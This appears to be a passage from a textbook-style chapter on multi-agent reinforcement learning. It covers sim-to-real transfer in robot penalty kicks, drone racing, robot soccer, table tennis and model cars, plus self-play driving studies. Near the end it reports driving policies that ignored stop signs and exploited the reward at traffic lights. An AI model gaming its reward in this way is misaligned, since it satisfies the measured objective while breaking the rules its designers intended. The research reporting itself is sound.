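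A low reward doesn't prove that the agents miscoordinated, because one agent may have played badly. DisQ also examines only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It needs access to the agents' value estimates, which the developer has but an outside tester may not. Those estimates must also be comparable. In VDN and QMIX, only the combined estimate has to predict the team's reward, so two agents' estimates can differ widely without any disagreement. Methods with a single centralized critic have no separate estimates to compare.

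Matching reward estimates don't guarantee that two players will coordinate, either. If one driver has learned to swerve left and the other to swerve right, both expect a reward of 1, so the gap between their estimates is zero just before they collide. Finding this failure still requires testing the two drivers together.

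## Taking strategies from the simulator to robots

Self-play in a simulator produces a strategy for the simulated game, but a physical robot always plays a slightly different game. The simulator's friction, air resistance and motor power are estimates. The robot's sensors capture only part of the scene, with a delay, and opponents may move in ways that nobody simulated.

Errors in the simulator's physics cause errors in the estimated payoffs. Suppose a robot attacker plays the maximin strategy computed in the simulator, but its leg motor is weaker than the simulated one, so its lob scores only 70% of the time against a keeper who comes out. A keeper who always comes out then reduces the attacker's scoring probability from 0.5 to 0.4. If the strategy had been computed with the correct 70% figure, the attacker would have shot low 58% of the time and guaranteed a scoring probability of 0.4375.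 The weak motor accounts for 0.0625 of the loss and the mistaken estimate for 0.0375.

### When the keeper can read the shot

The payoff matrix also assumes that both players choose at the same moment. But a robot takes time to carry out a choice, and its movement can reveal that choice to its opponent. *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a humanoid robot that shoots at a goal 7.5 metres away and a four-legged robot that tries to save the shot. The researchers first trained each robot's movements and froze them, then trained the strategies that command these movements by zero-sum self-play against a shared pool of policies.

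Half a second before the foot reached the ball, a predictor could tell with about 92% accuracy which side the shot would go to. In the attacker and keeper game, a keeper who read the shot that well and chose the best reply would cut the maximin attacker's chance of scoring from 0.5 to 0.22. But an early prediction could still turn out wrong, because the humanoid could change sides more than half the time until about 0.29 seconds before contact. Geng and colleagues measured this by restarting simulated kicks from intermediate positions, commanding a different side and counting how often the ball went there. The change succeeded 94.8% of the time at 0.8 metres from the ball and 2% at 0.5 metres.

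Reading a shot correctly can be nearly useless if the keeper does it too late. The basic keeper read 37% of shots correctly and saved 24%. A version that could wait before committing read 73% correctly but saved only 24.6%. A keeper with a better predictor read 72% correctly and saved 47.2%.

The value of waiting also depends on the physics. When the researchers raised the ball's launch speed by a quarter without retraining either robot, the keeper's spare time fell from 0.130 to 0.005 seconds, and its success rate after waiting fell from 74% to 47%. A keeper trained in a simulator with the wrong ball speed would therefore learn to wait too often or too rarely. All these figures come from simulation. On hardware, a late change of direction beat the keeper in one trial, and in another the keeper saved the shot despite one. These trials show that the behaviour can carry over to real robots,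 but not how often it does.

### Preparing a policy for hardware

Researchers usually prepare a policy for hardware in five steps, each addressing a different error. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure to race small drones through gates at up to 22 metres per second.

The first step is to measure the drone's physical properties, which removes errors that would repeat on every attempt. The drones weigh 220 grams, and the simulator models their inertia, thrust, drag and motor response. If one of these values is wrong, the real drone tends to miss in the same direction each time or fly consistently slower than the simulated one.

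Measurements are inexact and two drones of the same model differ slightly, so designers randomly vary the simulated physics during training. This is called domain randomization. If φ denotes the physical parameters and J(π, φ) the expected reward of policy π on a machine with those parameters, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average J(π, φ) over the random draws of φ. Geles and colleagues varied thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and mass by up to 5%. They also delayed the drone's actions by up to 40 milliseconds, during which a drone at top speed travels 88 centimetres.

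Training maximizes average performance, so the policy may still do badly on some machines within the range. A policy trained on too narrow a range may fly one drone well and crash another, while too wide a range may make the policy slow and cautious even in the simulator.

Randomizing a simulator's known parameters doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out. Racing drones push air down onto each other, and a drone trained alone never encounters this downwash. Geles and colleagues simulated it with particles that leave each propeller at speed √(T/(2ρA)), where T is the thrust, ρ the density of air and A the area the propeller sweeps. For their drones, this speed is about 7 metres per second in a hover and 18 at full thrust. They had two drones fly in circles, with one half a metre above the other. The lower drone's height varied considerably if it had trained without downwash, whereas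 a drone trained with downwash held its height and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air.

The third step deals with missing and late information. The critic can receive the full simulated state, but the policy receives only what the robot's sensors will provide. Geles and colleagues added noise to the measurements and sometimes hid an opponent. A designer can check this step before any robot moves by comparing how well the policy performs with exact readings and with degraded ones. A large drop in performance with degraded readings points to a problem with sensing.

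Next, the policy trains against a pool of opponents so that it doesn't rely on one opponent's habits. In the drone races, the opponents were past versions of the learner 75% of the time. By the end there were about 55 of these versions, and the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The rest of the time, the opponents came from a fixed set of 20 policies, four of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. If the pool is too uniform, the policy does well against copies of itself but crashes or loses against unfamiliar opponents.

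On hardware, all the remaining errors act at once, so it helps to test in stages. A robot that fails when alone probably has a problem with physics or sensing. If it fails only when its training partners are present, it has trouble interacting with others. If it fails only against unfamiliar opponents, it has probably come to rely on its training partners' habits.

These stages correspond to three claims that a report of a successful deployment can easily run together:

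- *Transfer to real physics:* the robot moves on hardware much as it did in simulation. A robot can show this alone.
- *Coordination without communication:* robots that trained together avoid or help each other without exchanging messages. If they broadcast their positions, they have shown something weaker.
- *Success against unfamiliar opponents:* the robot does well against players that had no part in its training.

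### Drone races with up to four competitors

Geles and colleagues trained one policy in simulated four-drone races. The critic received the same information as the policy, namely the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, the location of the next two gates, and the relative positions and velocities of the other drones. The training was centralized because one program ran all four drones and chose the opponents. The reward combined progress towards the next gate, a small bonus for race position and penalties for collisions and for flying too close to another drone.

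In the real-world tests, 42 motion-capture cameras supplied the same information. One desktop computer ran all the policies, but each policy used only its own drone's observations. The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, who had two hours of practice on the track. The table shows the average share of three laps completed before a crash, and the best finishing time.

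| Event | Trained drones: completed | Schaepper: completed | Trained drones: best time | Schaepper: best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 100% | 100% | 16.07 s | 17.11 s |
| Two trained drones | 100% | – | 16.31 s | – |
| Three trained drones | 100% | – | 16.17 s | – |
| Four trained drones | 90.9% | – | 16.81 s | – |
| One trained drone and Schaepper | 100% | 53.3% | 16.28 s | 17.09 s |
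| Three trained drones and Schaepper | 91.7% | 58.3% | 16.64 s | 25.78 s |

The 13 solo flights without a crash are good evidence of transfer to real physics. The races between trained drones tested coordination without messages, but the drones had almost perfect data on every drone's position, and there were only three races for each number of drones.

The nine races against Schaepper were a limited test of how the trained drones handle an unfamiliar opponent. Schaepper was usually behind and crashed while taking risks to catch up, so the trained drones seldom had to respond to him. One of them made contact with his drone in mid-air once. Geles and colleagues point out the same limitation in earlier research, in which a drone that beat champion pilots in duels led from start to finish in every race it completed.

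The comparison with training alone covers 64,000 simulated races. Drones trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, and won most often, but they failed to finish most of their races. Drones trained against the mixed pool averaged 4.96 seconds and completed more of the course than any other kind. When up to eight drones of the same kind raced each other, those trained against the pool crashed 23.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those trained alone. Part of this difference comes from missing information, because the drones trained alone could not observe their rivals.

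Four drones trained together in the same races avoided each other almost perfectly. When each raced copies of itself, average completion dropped to about 60%. The laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues similarly depended on their training partners. Drones trained against the mixed pool completed about 90% with four copies in a race, but only 56% with eight.

### Two drones and an erratic rival

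A drone can also lose to an unfamiliar opponent that flies badly. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) trained two 32-gram drones together. Each drone had its own critic, which received both drones' observations. Each policy received its own drone's velocity and orientation, the next two gates, and the opponent's position and velocity from motion capture. The reward was mainly for passing gates, with more for passing them first and a large bonus for finishing the lap first.

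They compared this policy with one trained alone and rewarded for approaching the next gate. In 50 simulated races on each track, the competitively trained drone won all 50 on a simple track and 42 on a harder one. In three real races on the harder track, it won two and drew one after a collision. On the simple track, its average speeds in simulation and on hardware differed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the drone trained alone.

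This comparison changes both the reward and the number of drones. A third policy, trained with the competitive reward but no competitor, isolates the effect of competition. On the simple track, it did almost as well as the competitively trained drone, losing 62% of their simulated races. On the harder track with obstacles, it never completed three laps in 50 attempts, whereas the competitively trained drone could handle the obstacles.

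A fourth policy, trained with a rival and a reward for both progress and overtaking, was the most troublesome opponent on hardware. It transferred badly to the real drones and did poorly against every opponent. Yet all three of its real races against the competitively trained drone ended in draws because both drones crashed. In two of those races, the competitively trained drone was clearly ahead when it crashed. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute its crashes to behaviour it had not met in training.

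This experiment therefore gives evidence that strategies learned in simulation can transfer to real physics, but its evidence on unfamiliar opponents is mixed, and it did not test teamwork. It also shows that the effects of transfer and of unfamiliar opponents are hard to separate on hardware, since an opponent whose own strategy fails to transfer may move in ways that never occurred in simulation.

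### Robot soccer with two attackers and a defender

Teams of legged robots have played soccer since the RoboCup contests of the 1990s, at first with hand-written movements and tactics. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* that earlier deployments of learned play on real legged robots were mainly limited to one robot against another. They trained four-legged robots to play one against one and two against one.

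Each robot first learned to walk, dribble and kick. Another policy then learned to choose, five times a second, one of these skills and a direction. Su and colleagues trained this policy with MAPPO, which uses a centralized critic. The attackers and the defender took turns learning, each against a pool of the other side's earlier versions. The policy received the relative positions of the ball, the goals and the other robots, and kept a memory of earlier observations.

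In 1,000 simulated games, the attackers won 89.2% against a defender that always chased the ball. They won 81.9% when the defender started from a wider range of positions, and 68.9% when the attackers did. The ball-chasing defender was part of the original training pool, so these games tested unfamiliar positions but not an unfamiliar opponent. Su and colleagues did not compare team training with training each attacker alone.

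On the field, the robots used their own laser scanners and computers, without external cameras. They passed and scored against the ball-chasing defender, and a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. In another game, a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored. So the skills and some of the tactics transferred, but there are no match scores to compare with the simulation.

The robots chose their actions separately but broadcast their positions by radio, so their passing shows coordination without shared plans. This is a weaker result than coordination without any communication. To test the stronger claim, Su and colleagues would have to switch off the radio and let each robot locate its teammate with its own scanner.

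### A human table-tennis player and rival cars

Freezing a robot's movement skills before it learns a strategy makes it easier to see where an improvement comes from. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to return a table-tennis ball to a chosen spot, then froze that skill while the robot learned where to aim through self-play. In simulation, the learned strategy won 73.1% of points against a robot that had the same movement skills but always aimed as far from its opponent as possible.

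The real robot then beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, winning 63% of the points. External cameras tracked the ball and the player. These games tested whether the robot's strategy transferred to real physics and whether it could beat one unfamiliar opponent. The ball model leaves out spin, so a player who used heavy spin might beat the robot by exploiting that omission rather than a weakness in its strategy.

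The gain from training with opponents is easiest to measure on hardware in a test with model racing cars, although the test did not use self-play. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale car against four simulated rivals that followed a fixed rule, steering towards the widest gap. The car's only inputs were its speed, its steering angle and ten distance readings from its laser scanner. The table compares how often this car and one trained alone overtook a single rival.

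| Training | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Against rule-based rivals | 88% | 87% |
| Alone | 55% | 56% |

Some of the rivals in these tests used learned policies that the car had not trained against, so the results suggest both that its strategy transfers to hardware and that it has some success against unfamiliar opponents. But the nearly equal scores overstate the transfer. Steering delays forced Steiner and colleagues to cut the real car's top speed from 2 to 1.5 metres per second, and they limited its rivals to 0.75 metres per second, so the car could go twice as fast as its rivals on hardware but only a third faster in simulation. The learned rivals also made the task easier by steering away from collisions, which a determined opponent might not do.

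### Self-play driving that has not left the simulator

Self-play has produced driving policies on a much larger scale, but the evidence for those discussed here comes from simulation. According to *SPACeR* (2025), an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. *SPACeR* also warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

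*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of the city without human driving data, and their developers tested them on two standard simulators. In purpose-built scenarios, the policies usually turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. In self-play, the other cars run the same policy and can learn to make room. Randomizing the physics would not remove this reliance, because it comes from how the other drivers behave.

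Self-play may not help even in simulation. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car in recorded and rule-based traffic with a self-play policy that also controlled up to ten other cars. They performed about the same on average, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. In simulated racing, however, *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) reports that a form of self-play made policies more robust against unfamiliar opponents than standard reinforcement learning did.

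Before a road test, a designer can check whether a policy relies on other cars to cooperate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its self-play policies with policies from separate training runs and among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and reports that the policies' gains persisted in both tests. Replayed cars don't react to the policy, so a policy that depends on them to make room will probably crash. For the same reason, this test cannot show how human drivers would respond to the policy.
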